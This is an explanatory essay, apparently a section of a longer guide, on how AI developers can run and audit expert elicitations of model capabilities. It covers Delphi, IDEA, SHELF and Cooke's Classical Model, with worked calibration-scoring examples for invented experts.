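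Seniority is a poor way to choose among candidates. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops for 123 people in fields such as medicine, ecology and plant and animal health, from novices to scientists with decades of experience. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, then answered 5 to 10 factual questions from their field, discussed them, and answered again. They largely agreed on who the best experts were, even when their only information was a one-minute introduction. In every workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94).

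But the ratings were poor predictors of who would be right. The correlation between an expert's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that better-regarded experts made smaller errors. None of the correlations was statistically significant. After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as its most respected member or more so, though in one workshop that member was slightly more accurate.

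Hanea and colleagues cite this study among others for the claim that there is "no correlation" between credentials and the quality of judgments. That goes a little too far, because five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, one only barely, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to rule out a modest link. Later results are also mixed. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, in which 76 participants answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference by title, age or employer, but people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. The replicability study found no link with education, publications or experience, but a moderate one with skill in statistics.

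Working on the exact topic may not help either. According to *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own specialty. Their forecasts of those studies were also slightly less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance. None of this research concerned AI capabilities, but it suggests that a reviewer should be unimpressed by a record that justifies the panel only with job titles and publication lists. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them.

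### Interests, access and appointment

Anthropic had surveyed only its own staff. The US Department of Energy had a similar problem at Yucca Mountain, its proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) note in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* that critics had faulted the department for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside review. Staff still belong on the panel, since Expert A knows the 200 tasks first-hand, even though A's shares may lose value if the developer has to slow down.

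Bojke and colleagues doubt that an entirely unbiased expert exists. They recommend collecting declarations of personal and financial interests and choosing people with a range of views, in the hope that their biases balance out. That works only if the biases on each side are about equally strong and held by about the same number of experts. On a panel of six employees and two critics, the average will lean towards the employees. The organisers of both the air pollution and the chicken studies allowed only one expert per organisation. The same rule here would limit the developer to Expert A. Interests include shares, research grants, work for a competitor, and a public reputation for saying that AI is or is not dangerous.

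The timing of the declarations also matters, and one dated after the estimates is a bad sign. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were developing guidance on elicitation, the agency's commissioners wanted experts to declare conflicts and biases at the beginning of the process. If the record lists interests next to estimates, a reader can also average the estimates of the developer's staff and of outsiders separately. A large gap between the two averages doesn't prove bias, since staff may know more, but the developer should explain it.

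Outsiders can narrow that knowledge gap if they get proper access to the model. Besides the access details that METR wanted from Anthropic, the record should state what tools each expert had and whether the safeguards were on. A low estimate from someone who spent one afternoon with a restricted version may reflect the restrictions more than the model. In the invented example, B and C would also need the task list and the staff's time records.

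Whoever appoints the panel has considerable influence over the answer. Hanea and colleagues think the analyst and the facilitator should be neutral about the outcome, which is hard to arrange when the developer pays both. For the air pollution study, the organisers searched the literature for people with at least two papers on the subject, asked them to nominate experts, and invited those with the most nominations. The organisers therefore didn't choose the experts themselves, but nominations favour the kind of standing that Burgman and colleagues found to be a weak guide. Bojke and colleagues warn that nominations can also produce a panel of similar people. They prefer a profile matrix, a grid of the backgrounds and viewpoints the panel needs, which the analyst then fills with experts.

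NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) sets the aim of representing "the center, body, and range of the technical community's views". People disagree about who belongs to that community for AI risk, so a developer could follow this advice faithfully and still get the answer it prefers through its choice of who counts as a member. One remedy is for the developer to choose some of the panelists and an outside body the rest, under rules that both publish beforehand. The record should also name everyone they invited, including those who declined, and everyone they considered but did not invite. An auditor can then ask for an explanation if all the well-known critics were considered but not invited.

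## Collecting estimates and discussing them: Delphi and IDEA

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and in a meeting they tend to follow whoever talks most. Dalkey and Helmer designed Delphi to avoid the meeting by having experts give their estimates privately. The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates but adds a discussion and a question format meant to produce more realistic ranges.

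### How often the truth falls outside the range

If someone gives 90% ranges for 40 quantities, about 36 of the ranges should contain the true value. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that the hit rate (the share of ranges that contain the true value) is usually 30 to 60% in experiments, which would be 12 to 24 of the 40. Most of those experiments asked students about things like the gestation period of an elephant, so one might hope that experts do better in their own field.

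McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert in one half. The researchers told the students to expect about four of their ranges to miss the truth. On questions with a percentage as the answer, the ranges contained the truth 44% of the time in people's own field and 41% in the other group's. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%.

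The middles of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. So a panel's best guesses may be much better than its estimates of how wrong those guesses could be. Most readers won't expect this. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, and the students expected experts to have a hit rate of about 75%.

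These experts knew about the things they were estimating but didn't make such estimates for a living. Expert A is in the same position and has probably never had to estimate how long 200 research tasks would take without AI. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study of professional auditors whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the true balance 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training and a chance to revise their answers, so it is hard to tell whether the training or their profession explains the result.

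In an elicitation, a range should be wide enough to match its stated probability, because a developer that plans around a 95% quantile needs the true value to fall below it 95% of the time. Some people defend narrower ranges as more useful. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the example of a dinner guest who says "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be little help to the host. It also includes the convincing reply that people can talk this way in daily life and still widen the range when a researcher asks for 90%.

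How overconfident people are depends partly on the form of the question. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave a range. That supports asking separately about the chance of 200 hours or more. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, review findings that people are less overconfident if they give the low and high figures separately, and if they choose a range first and then say how sure they are of it. In one study, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right, and 50% ranges were too wide.

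### A Delphi study, round by round

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features of the method: anonymous answers, several rounds with controlled feedback between them, and a group answer that the organisers calculate from the individual ones. In the first round, each expert answers the same questionnaire alone. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers), often with a summary of people's reasons. In the second round, each expert sees how their answer compares and can change it.

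In the invented example, A might learn that the panel's median was lower than A's figure, and that someone had argued that staff spend much of the time they save checking the model's work. A would not learn that the argument came from B, the economist. With only three experts, A could probably guess, so anonymity is another reason to have a larger panel.

Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the loudest or most senior person. Dalkey observed "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". At an AI developer, names also have to be hidden from the employer, because A is unlikely to give a high figure freely if the executive in charge of the release will see A's name beside it.

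Controlling the feedback gives the facilitator a lot of power. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, notes that because the experts never meet, the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information. A facilitator who summarises one side's reasons well and the other side's badly could move the whole panel, and a reader could not detect this from the numbers alone. The record should therefore contain each feedback sheet exactly as the experts received it.

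A study usually stops when answers hardly change from one round to the next, as *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes. The panel may still disagree at that point. If half the panel says 5%, the other half says 40%, and nobody moves, the study is finished and the disagreement is part of the result. The facilitator should write down the stopping rule before the first round, because anyone who can choose when to stop after seeing the answers can influence the result. More rounds don't necessarily improve accuracy. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards.

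Delphi does not by itself correct ranges that are too narrow. Many Delphi studies ask each expert only for a single figure. If the record contains only these figures, their spread can make the panel look much surer than it is. Dalkey asked two groups for quartiles instead and combined their answers into a distribution for each group. On average, these distributions were three times as wide as the spread of single estimates.

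### Does Delphi improve accuracy, or only agreement?

Dalkey's experiments used university students and questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. None of the eleven groups had more answers get worse than get better, but Dalkey acknowledged that the improvement was "not particularly impressive".

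*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) is the standard review of the later evidence. In twelve studies, Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, in which the organisers simply combine people's separate estimates; they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary groups that talked freely, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

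Those counts are encouraging, but they show how often Delphi did better, not by how much. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea, which makes the results hard to generalise. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant details. The evidence is decent support for choosing Delphi over an unstructured meeting, but it does not establish how accurate a panel on AI capabilities would be.

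Critics worry that experts move towards the median merely because it is the median, which makes the panel look more certain without having learned anything. Dalkey's data partly support this. How far people moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth. The spread of answers also shrank by more than the gain in accuracy could justify, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. An auditor should therefore not accept a narrow second-round spread as evidence that the panel is right.

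One reply is that even conformity can improve the average if the more accurate people keep their first answers. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true value is 100. Three people say 110 and three say 200, so the mean is 155. If the first group keeps its answer and the second moves halfway to the mean, to 177.5, the new mean is about 144, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything except what the others said.

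This can't be the whole explanation, because a median doesn't move if everyone just shifts towards it without crossing it. Dalkey also found a weaker tendency for people to move towards the true answer, as if the feedback had prompted them to use knowledge they had left out the first time, but he could not explain how.

Bolger and colleagues put more direct pressure on people. They asked 252 people for ten yes-or-no forecasts about current events, then showed each of them a simulated panel that disagreed with them by two to one and gave reasons. There was little conformity. Even in the conditions where people changed the most answers, they changed only slightly more than one in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced out, so accuracy did not improve. Bolger and colleagues point out that real Delphi studies usually produce much more change. A yes-or-no answer also leaves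 no room for a small adjustment.

In Dalkey's experiments, too, a group that exchanged written reasons improved no more than one that saw only the numbers. But those students were guessing at almanac facts from general knowledge and had little to teach one another. A research engineer, an economist and a model tester have seen different evidence, so they have more to gain from exchanging reasons. IDEA is built on the assumption that experts will benefit from this exchange.

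### IDEA step by step

IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgments about biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps for someone who has never run an elicitation.

The facilitator first holds a meeting or call to explain the procedure and go through the wording of the questions. From then until the discussion, the experts must not talk to each other about the elicitation, but they may consult anyone else and any source. Each expert investigates the questions and submits a private first estimate.

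Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background information until after this round, because experts tend to anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one. The developer in the example could not follow this advice completely, because B and C can't answer without the task list and the staff's time records. But the developer could hold back its own estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

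Next, the analyst cleans the data, asking participants whether apparent errors are mistakes. They may have typed a figure into the wrong box, given a proportion where the question asked for a percentage, or put their lowest value above their highest. Unlike Anthropic in its February survey, the analyst should query every illogical answer, whichever conclusion it favours, and keep the original entry in the record.

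The experts then receive a graph of everyone's estimates under code names and discuss it, either in a workshop or remotely. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value turn out high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up different readings of the question and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then privately gives a second and final estimate, and the analyst averages these, leaving out anyone who dropped out after the first round. The panel sees the result and approves it.

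Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, everyone except one participant, code-named LouLou, gave a best guess of 0.50 or lower, but LouLou's answer raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Most of the improvement came from correcting one extreme answer, and the first-round median would already have been close to the truth. Hemming and colleagues still advise against simply deleting outliers, because a person who gives an extreme answer may have a good reason for it. On a panel about AI, that person might be the only one who has watched the model do the task.

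### The four-part question, worked for Expert A

In IDEA, experts normally answer four questions about a quantity: What is the lowest plausible value? What is the highest? What is your best guess? How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest? The confidence should be between 50% and 100%, because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the true value is probably outside the range, which people rarely believe.

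Suppose A answers 120 hours, 200 hours, 150 hours and 60%. Dividing by the 100 hours that staff spent with AI turns these into factors of 1.2, 2.0 and 1.5. Other experts will have chosen other confidence levels, so the analyst stretches or shrinks every range to the same level. Hemming and colleagues usually use 80 or 90%. To get from 60% to 90%, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5:

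Lower end: 1.5 − (1.5 − 1.2) × 1.5 = 1.05

Upper end: 1.5 + (2.0 − 1.5) × 1.5 = 2.25

A's 90% range is therefore 1.05 to 2.25. To get the chance of a factor of two or more, the analyst treats the ends of this range as the 5% and 95% quantiles and the best guess of 1.5 as the median, and assumes that the probability is spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles. That puts 45% of the probability between 1.5 and 2.25. A third of that interval lies above 2.0, which gives 15%, and adding the 5% above 2.25 gives 20%.

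The developer has promised to act at exactly this level. The stretching does not affect the figure. A was 60% sure that the factor was between 1.2 and 2.0, which leaves 40% outside that range, and the calculation puts half of that, 20%, above 2.0. If A thought a surprise was much more likely to be on the high side, A's probability for a factor above 2.0 could be 30% or more. A's four answers don't include how A would divide the 40% between the high and low sides.

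Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that they do not define the best guess as a median and that the basic protocol was not designed to produce a full probability distribution. Anyone who builds one should document the assumptions and explain them to the experts. In this case the analyst can use A's separate answer about the chance of 200 hours or more. For the probability of a single event, IDEA has a three-part version that asks for the lowest, highest and best estimates and leaves out the confidence question.

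The four-part question reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tried it on 79 specialists in infectious disease and ecology across three studies. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier research. In the two relevant studies, the four-part version also seemed to do better than a three-part version with a fixed confidence level, though the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

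Mandel and colleagues used the same stretching formula with members of the public, whose 80% ranges contained the truth 62 to 67% of the time. They also tested whether it helps to ask for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, which is supposed to make people consider a wider range of possibilities. Asking in this order made no significant difference to the accuracy of best guesses in eight of nine tests, although the three experiments combined showed a small benefit. The order takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to change it, but it is not a reliable way to improve accuracy.

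The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that no mathematical correction for narrow ranges will work consistently, but that some psychological ones might help a lot. On that view, IDEA's method is useful because it makes experts think about how sure they are, and stretching their ranges mainly puts them on the same scale. An auditor should still treat A's 90% range as probably too narrow.

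### Averaging the ranges

Combining several people's ranges can also reduce overconfidence, as Park and Budescu (2015) found in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, which reanalysed two earlier data sets. Hemming and colleagues recommend combining ranges by averaging the experts' lower ends, best guesses and upper ends separately, because this is quick and participants understand it. But they also report that two recent analyses, drawing on 73 past elicitations, found that this method performed poorly compared with a linear pool, which averages whole probability distributions.

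The difference is largest when experts disagree. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the factor is 1.0 to 1.2 and another's is 2.0 to 2.4. Averaging the ends gives 1.5 to 1.8, a range that both experts consider very unlikely, and suggests almost no chance of a factor of two or more. A linear pool keeps both opinions and puts that chance at nearly 50%. A developer with a 20% rule would act on one result but not the other. It should therefore use the linear pool, or at least choose its method before anyone answers.

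### IDEA's record

The fullest early test of IDEA was a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasting suits such a test because researchers can eventually check the estimates against what happened. Hemming and colleagues report that the tournament supported using diverse groups, showing people each other's estimates, and discussing what the questions meant. Adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process made the answers more accurate. People's past performance could also identify the most valuable forecasters, which is the idea behind performance weighting. Hemming and colleagues present these as general findings and do not say how much discussion improved accuracy.

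In ecology, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* used the whole procedure remotely to collect estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. The 76 participants worked in eight groups and estimated 14 quantities that the researchers could later check. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and feedback and discussion improved both. Workshops run by Burgman and colleagues had similar results.

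The repliCATS project used IDEA to judge whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. In the replicability study that found a link between accuracy and statistical skill, five groups of five people assessed 25 claims that had already been tested by replication. They classified 21 of them (84%) correctly. The task resembles a capability judgment in one respect, since participants had to weigh written evidence and give a probability. The result is good, but it comes from a small sample and measures the accuracy of the final answers, not what the discussion added to them.

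It is unclear how much of the improvement between first and second estimates comes from discussion, since people may do better simply because they think again. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which people imagined that their first estimate was wrong, made another, and became more accurate by averaging the two, without talking to anybody. A clean test would compare panels that discuss between rounds with panels that answer twice without discussion. A developer could run a small version of this test by having half of its panel give second estimates before the discussion starts.

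### When the group has to agree: SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which starts much like IDEA. Experts privately give their limits and then their quantiles, and the facilitator shows everyone the resulting distributions. After the discussion, the experts agree on a single distribution, whereas in IDEA they give second estimates for an analyst to average. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all their judgments and hearing the discussion, so they don't have to adopt the distribution as their own opinion.

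Through discussion, a group can take account of the experts' reasons, which are lost in an average. Suppose five experts put the chance of a factor of two or more at 2% and a sixth puts it at 30%. The equally weighted average is a little under 7%, whatever their reasons. But an impartial observer should move most of the way to 30% if the sixth expert has found that the time records leave out most of the work the model does overnight, and should stay near 2% if that expert has misread the question.

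The group may change its estimate for worse reasons, such as the sixth expert being tired or junior. Dalkey describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast economic indices. Two groups that had completed a Delphi exercise then met to agree on answers. One group made three of four answers worse, and the other made four of five worse. These are only nine answers, and the students had no trained facilitator and were not asked to imagine an impartial observer. Groups that had worked informally from the start mostly improved their answers when they met. Still, the study suggests that private estimates can lose some of their value when people have to turn them into a consensus.

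### What each procedure leaves for an auditor

A complete Delphi file contains everyone's answers in each round and the feedback they saw in between. An auditor can recalculate the result, see which experts changed their answers, and check whether they moved towards the median without giving a reason. Since all communication goes through the facilitator, no important conversation should be missing. The file may contain few reasons, though, unless the facilitator asked for them. Dalkey liked that anonymity lets experts share responsibility, which encourages candour but leaves nobody answerable for a particular number. The facilitator can keep a sealed list of names that a reviewer with full access may open.

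With IDEA, the auditor also gets an account of the discussion. Hemming and colleagues want organisers to document every step and publish the individual second-round estimates beside the average. For a capability judgment, the first-round estimates should be published too. If the pooled chance was 24% before the discussion and 17% after it, something said in the discussion brought the estimate below the developer's 20% line, and the auditor needs to know what it was. A recording or a neutral person's notes would help, since the facilitator's own summary may be as selective as a feedback sheet. The auditor should also look for the original four answers, because A's stretched range of 1.05 to 2.25 does not show that A was only 60% confident in the original range.

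SHELF provides standard forms for recording the private judgments, the discussion and the agreed distribution. The forms may be a better record of the panel's thinking than a table of estimates. But the agreed distribution isn't calculated from the private judgments by a formula, so an auditor cannot recalculate it and has to decide whether the recorded arguments justify it. That makes SHELF harder to check when the developer has an interest in the answer. A developer that prefers SHELF could have each expert privately record a final probability before the group agrees on one, so that a reviewer can see how far the consensus is from the average of those probabilities.

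## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In Delphi and IDEA, the analyst usually gives every expert's final estimate equal weight. Under Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst weights the estimates by the experts' scores on calibration questions. In the invented example, this raises the pooled chance of a factor of two or more from 17% to 26%. The developer's threshold for acting is 20%, so whether it acts depends on the weighting rule.

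### Four bins

Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every question. A calibration question might ask how much faster programmers worked in a trial whose results the analyst has but the experts haven't seen. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile.

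Suppose there are ten calibration questions. For Expert A, the research engineer, one true answer fell in the lowest bin, four in each of the two middle bins and one in the highest, so A's counts are 1, 4, 4, 1. Expert B, the economist, has counts of 3, 2, 2, 3. Six of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained about nine. Expert C, the model tester, has counts of 0, 5, 4, 1.

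### The calibration score

The analyst needs a number for the mismatch between the observed shares, s, and the expected shares, p. Cooke uses a standard quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For A, it is

2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.044

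Even a well-calibrated expert will show some mismatch by bad luck. The calibration score is therefore the chance that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would show a mismatch at least this large. With N questions, it is

calibration score = P(chi-square with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

2N × I approximately follows chi-square, a standard statistical distribution, if the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent. A's 2N × I is 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83, and C's is 1.50, which gives 0.68. B's is 15.0, which gives 0.0018, so fewer than two in a thousand well-calibrated experts would do as badly as B.

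A score of 0.83 means that A's results would be unsurprising from a well-calibrated expert, not that there is an 83% chance A is well calibrated. It is also the highest possible score with ten questions, because an exact match would require half an answer in each outer bin. Hanea and Nane note that a score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

Experts often do as badly as B did. In 49 studies since 2006, only 140 of the 530 experts scored above 0.05 (Cooke, 2022, *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*).

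The analyst scores the ten answers together because a separate score for each would miss some obvious failures. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of heads at one half on each of 100 coin tosses. If the analyst scores each toss separately and adds the scores, the expert's total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the expert was wrong about the coin.

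### The information score

The Classical Model also has an information score, which generally rewards narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% of its length at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin and compares the result with an even spread over the whole interval:

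information score = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is a bin's share of the whole interval. The expert's overall score is the average over the calibration questions.

Hanea and Nane score several examples for a percentage between 0 and 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. But quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, although their range is three times as wide as 40 to 60. They score this high because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17, which counts as very informative.

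The information score also depends on the rest of the panel. If one expert gives an extremely high upper figure, the whole interval widens and everyone else gets a higher information score. An auditor therefore can't compare information scores between studies. Calibration scores can be compared only between studies with the same number of questions, or after adjusting for the difference.

### From scores to weights

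An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets zero weight. Otherwise, the weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and the information scores are 0.6 for A, 1.8 for B and 1.2 for C.

| Expert | Bin counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of a factor of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 20% |
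| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 0 | 1% |
| C | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 30% |

With equal weighting, the pooled chance is (20% + 1% + 30%) / 3, or 17%. With performance weighting, it is 0.38 × 20% + 0.62 × 30%, or 26%.

C has more weight than A despite a slightly lower calibration score, because C's ranges are much more informative. B's ranges are the most informative, but B would have only 0.2% of the weight even without a cut-off. Cooke notes that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on the method, reports that the best and worst calibration scores in a study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. So experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

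B's low score shows that B's ranges were too narrow on the calibration questions, but B's 1% could still turn out to be the best of the three estimates about the developer's research. The Classical Model relies on the assumption that performance on one set of questions predicts performance on another. Settling whether weighting makes the pooled answer more accurate takes data from many panels.

### How much one question can matter

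If A's counts had been 2, 3, 3, 2, with two more surprises, A's calibration score would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.10 and A's weight from 38% to 7%, leaving C with almost all the weight. The pooled chance would have risen only to 29%, and the developer would still have acted, because neither A's estimate nor C's is below 20%.

Changes in B's results matter more. If B's counts had been 2, 3, 3, 2, B would have passed the cut-off and the pooled chance would have been 23%. Moving one of the two answers below B's low figure to just above it would have changed those counts to 1, 4, 3, 2 and the pooled chance to 19%. Whether the developer applied stronger safeguards would then have depended on a single calibration question.

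Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into moderate differences between calibration scores. They compare two experts who gave the same estimates for ten questions, except that four of one expert's middle figures were exactly right. By convention, a true answer equal to the middle figure goes in the bin below it, so that expert's counts were 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score was 0.39 instead of 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated. Their advice is sensible for reading the scores, but the weights are proportional to those scores. If A had been the expert with four exact middle figures, A's weight would have fallen from 38% to 22%.

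Using more than ten questions with known answers would help. Cooke describes ten as a compromise that can distinguish between experts only if they differ greatly. The chi-square approximation is also poor with ten. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the panel has a day or more and no more than 35 target questions.

Extra questions help much less if their answers share a cause, because the score treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose all ten questions concern models released in the same month, and those models turn out much better than anyone expected. That one surprise will make every expert miss on the same side several times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated well-calibrated experts and found that 2.9% scored below 0.05 with ten independent questions, 14.3% with ten strongly related questions,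 and 68.4% with a hundred strongly related questions. Those hundred questions contained about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Cooke defends the independence assumption as something the analyst wants from experts, who shouldn't need to learn from one answer that their other ranges are too narrow. This defence works when an expert is overconfident throughout. It is less convincing when one surprise affects several answers, since Calleo shows that even an ideal expert who makes full use of the evidence can make related errors.

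The analyst can correct for related questions by replacing N in the formula with a smaller effective number. If the ten questions in the example counted as only five, B's calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, just above the cut-off. B would get 6% of the weight and the pooled chance would be 25%, so the decision would not change. Calleo applied assumed corrections to 45 published studies. When the effective number was half the actual number, more than 5% of the total weight shifted between experts in 44% of the studies, but a different expert received the most weight in only 9%. Estimating the right correction is difficult because it is hard to tell whether a panel shares a bias or was surprised by the same thing.

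### Why honest answers pay in the long run

A scoring rule is proper if experts maximize their expected score by stating what they believe. In the Classical Model, this holds only in the long run, as the number of calibration questions grows. Suppose an expert narrows their ranges to look more informative, so that 20% of the true answers fall outside them instead of 10%. With ten questions, the counts could easily be 1, 4, 4, 1, which gives a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. With a hundred questions and the same shares, the score is 0.03.

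Given enough questions, an honest expert can expect a higher score than a dishonest one. A dishonest expert's mismatch, I, settles above zero, so 2N × I keeps growing with the number of questions, N, and the calibration score falls towards zero. An honest expert's mismatch shrinks as questions accumulate, and the calibration score averages about 0.5 however many there are. The information score can't reverse this if it stays within fixed limits. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves the result for any cut-off above zero, assuming that the expert regards the questions as independent.

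Ten questions are too few to give experts in a real panel more than a weak incentive to be honest. Critics cited by Calleo also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule in the ordinary sense.

The scores cover only the calibration questions, which is a more serious problem for a capability call. Expert A, who owns shares in the developer, could answer all ten calibration questions honestly, receive a large weight, and then understate the probability on the question the analyst needs answered. The analyst can make this harder by mixing the two kinds of question. Hanea and Nane point out that experts will recognise some calibration questions about the past but may not recognise those about results due shortly. A would surely recognise a question about A's employer, though, so declarations of interest remain necessary.

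Cooke rejects choosing the weights that give the pooled answer the best score on the calibration questions because, with real data, such weights generally don't reflect how well the individual experts did. Experts' weights would look haphazard, and experts might bias their answers to influence the result.

### Choosing the cut-off

The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its value. Cooke describes three ways to choose one. The analyst can fix it at a conventional level, typically 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert keeps some weight. The analyst can also optimise it by trying each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, pooling the experts who pass, and scoring each pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information.

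In the example, the candidate cutoffs are 0.0018, which keeps everyone; 0.68, which keeps A and C; and 0.83, which keeps only A. The first two give a pooled chance of 26%, and the third gives A's own 20%, which is exactly the developer's threshold. The analyst can't tell from the bin counts alone which cutoff's pool would score best, because scoring a pool requires the experts' actual quantiles.

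Optimising usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke argues that the others are not "rejected", since the smaller group already captures their contribution and their answers still help to set the interval for the information score. In an ice sheet study that Hanea and Nane describe, removing one expert with zero weight lowered the calibration score of the pooled answer from 0.7 to 0.3. Cooke's argument is fair for the method in general, but it hardly applies to B, whose 1% is far from the other two estimates, so the record should include B's reasons as well as B's score.

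A whole panel can also be poorly calibrated. In a study of political violence that Calleo re-analysed, all 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the optimised weights gave 98.2% of the influence to one of them. Because weights always add up to 100%, a table of weights can make an expert look reliable even when the whole panel did badly. With a fixed calibration cut-off of 0.05, nobody would have passed, and the analyst would have had to report that. Hanea and Nane think equal weighting is the better choice when everyone is poorly calibrated.

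For a capability call, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 seems the best default. Outsiders can understand it without special software, and it is less likely to leave the decision to one person. In Calleo's simulations, the optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weighting on new questions, while weights without a cut-off did clearly better. This evidence is only suggestive because the experts were simulated.

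The analyst normally uses each expert's average information score over the calibration questions, which gives one set of weights for every question. With item weights, the analyst instead uses the expert's information score on each question, so experts who know little about a question can reduce their influence on it by widening their ranges. But an expert can also gain influence on the target question by narrowing their range, which nobody can yet check. One set of weights is safer when experts have an interest in the outcome.

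### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Once the analyst has the weights, they can average the experts' judgments in two ways. In a linear pool, the analyst averages the probabilities that the experts put on exceeding each possible value, such as 200 hours. In quantile averaging, the analyst averages the values that the experts gave at each probability level, such as 95%. IDEA's quick method of averaging the ends of ranges is a form of quantile averaging.

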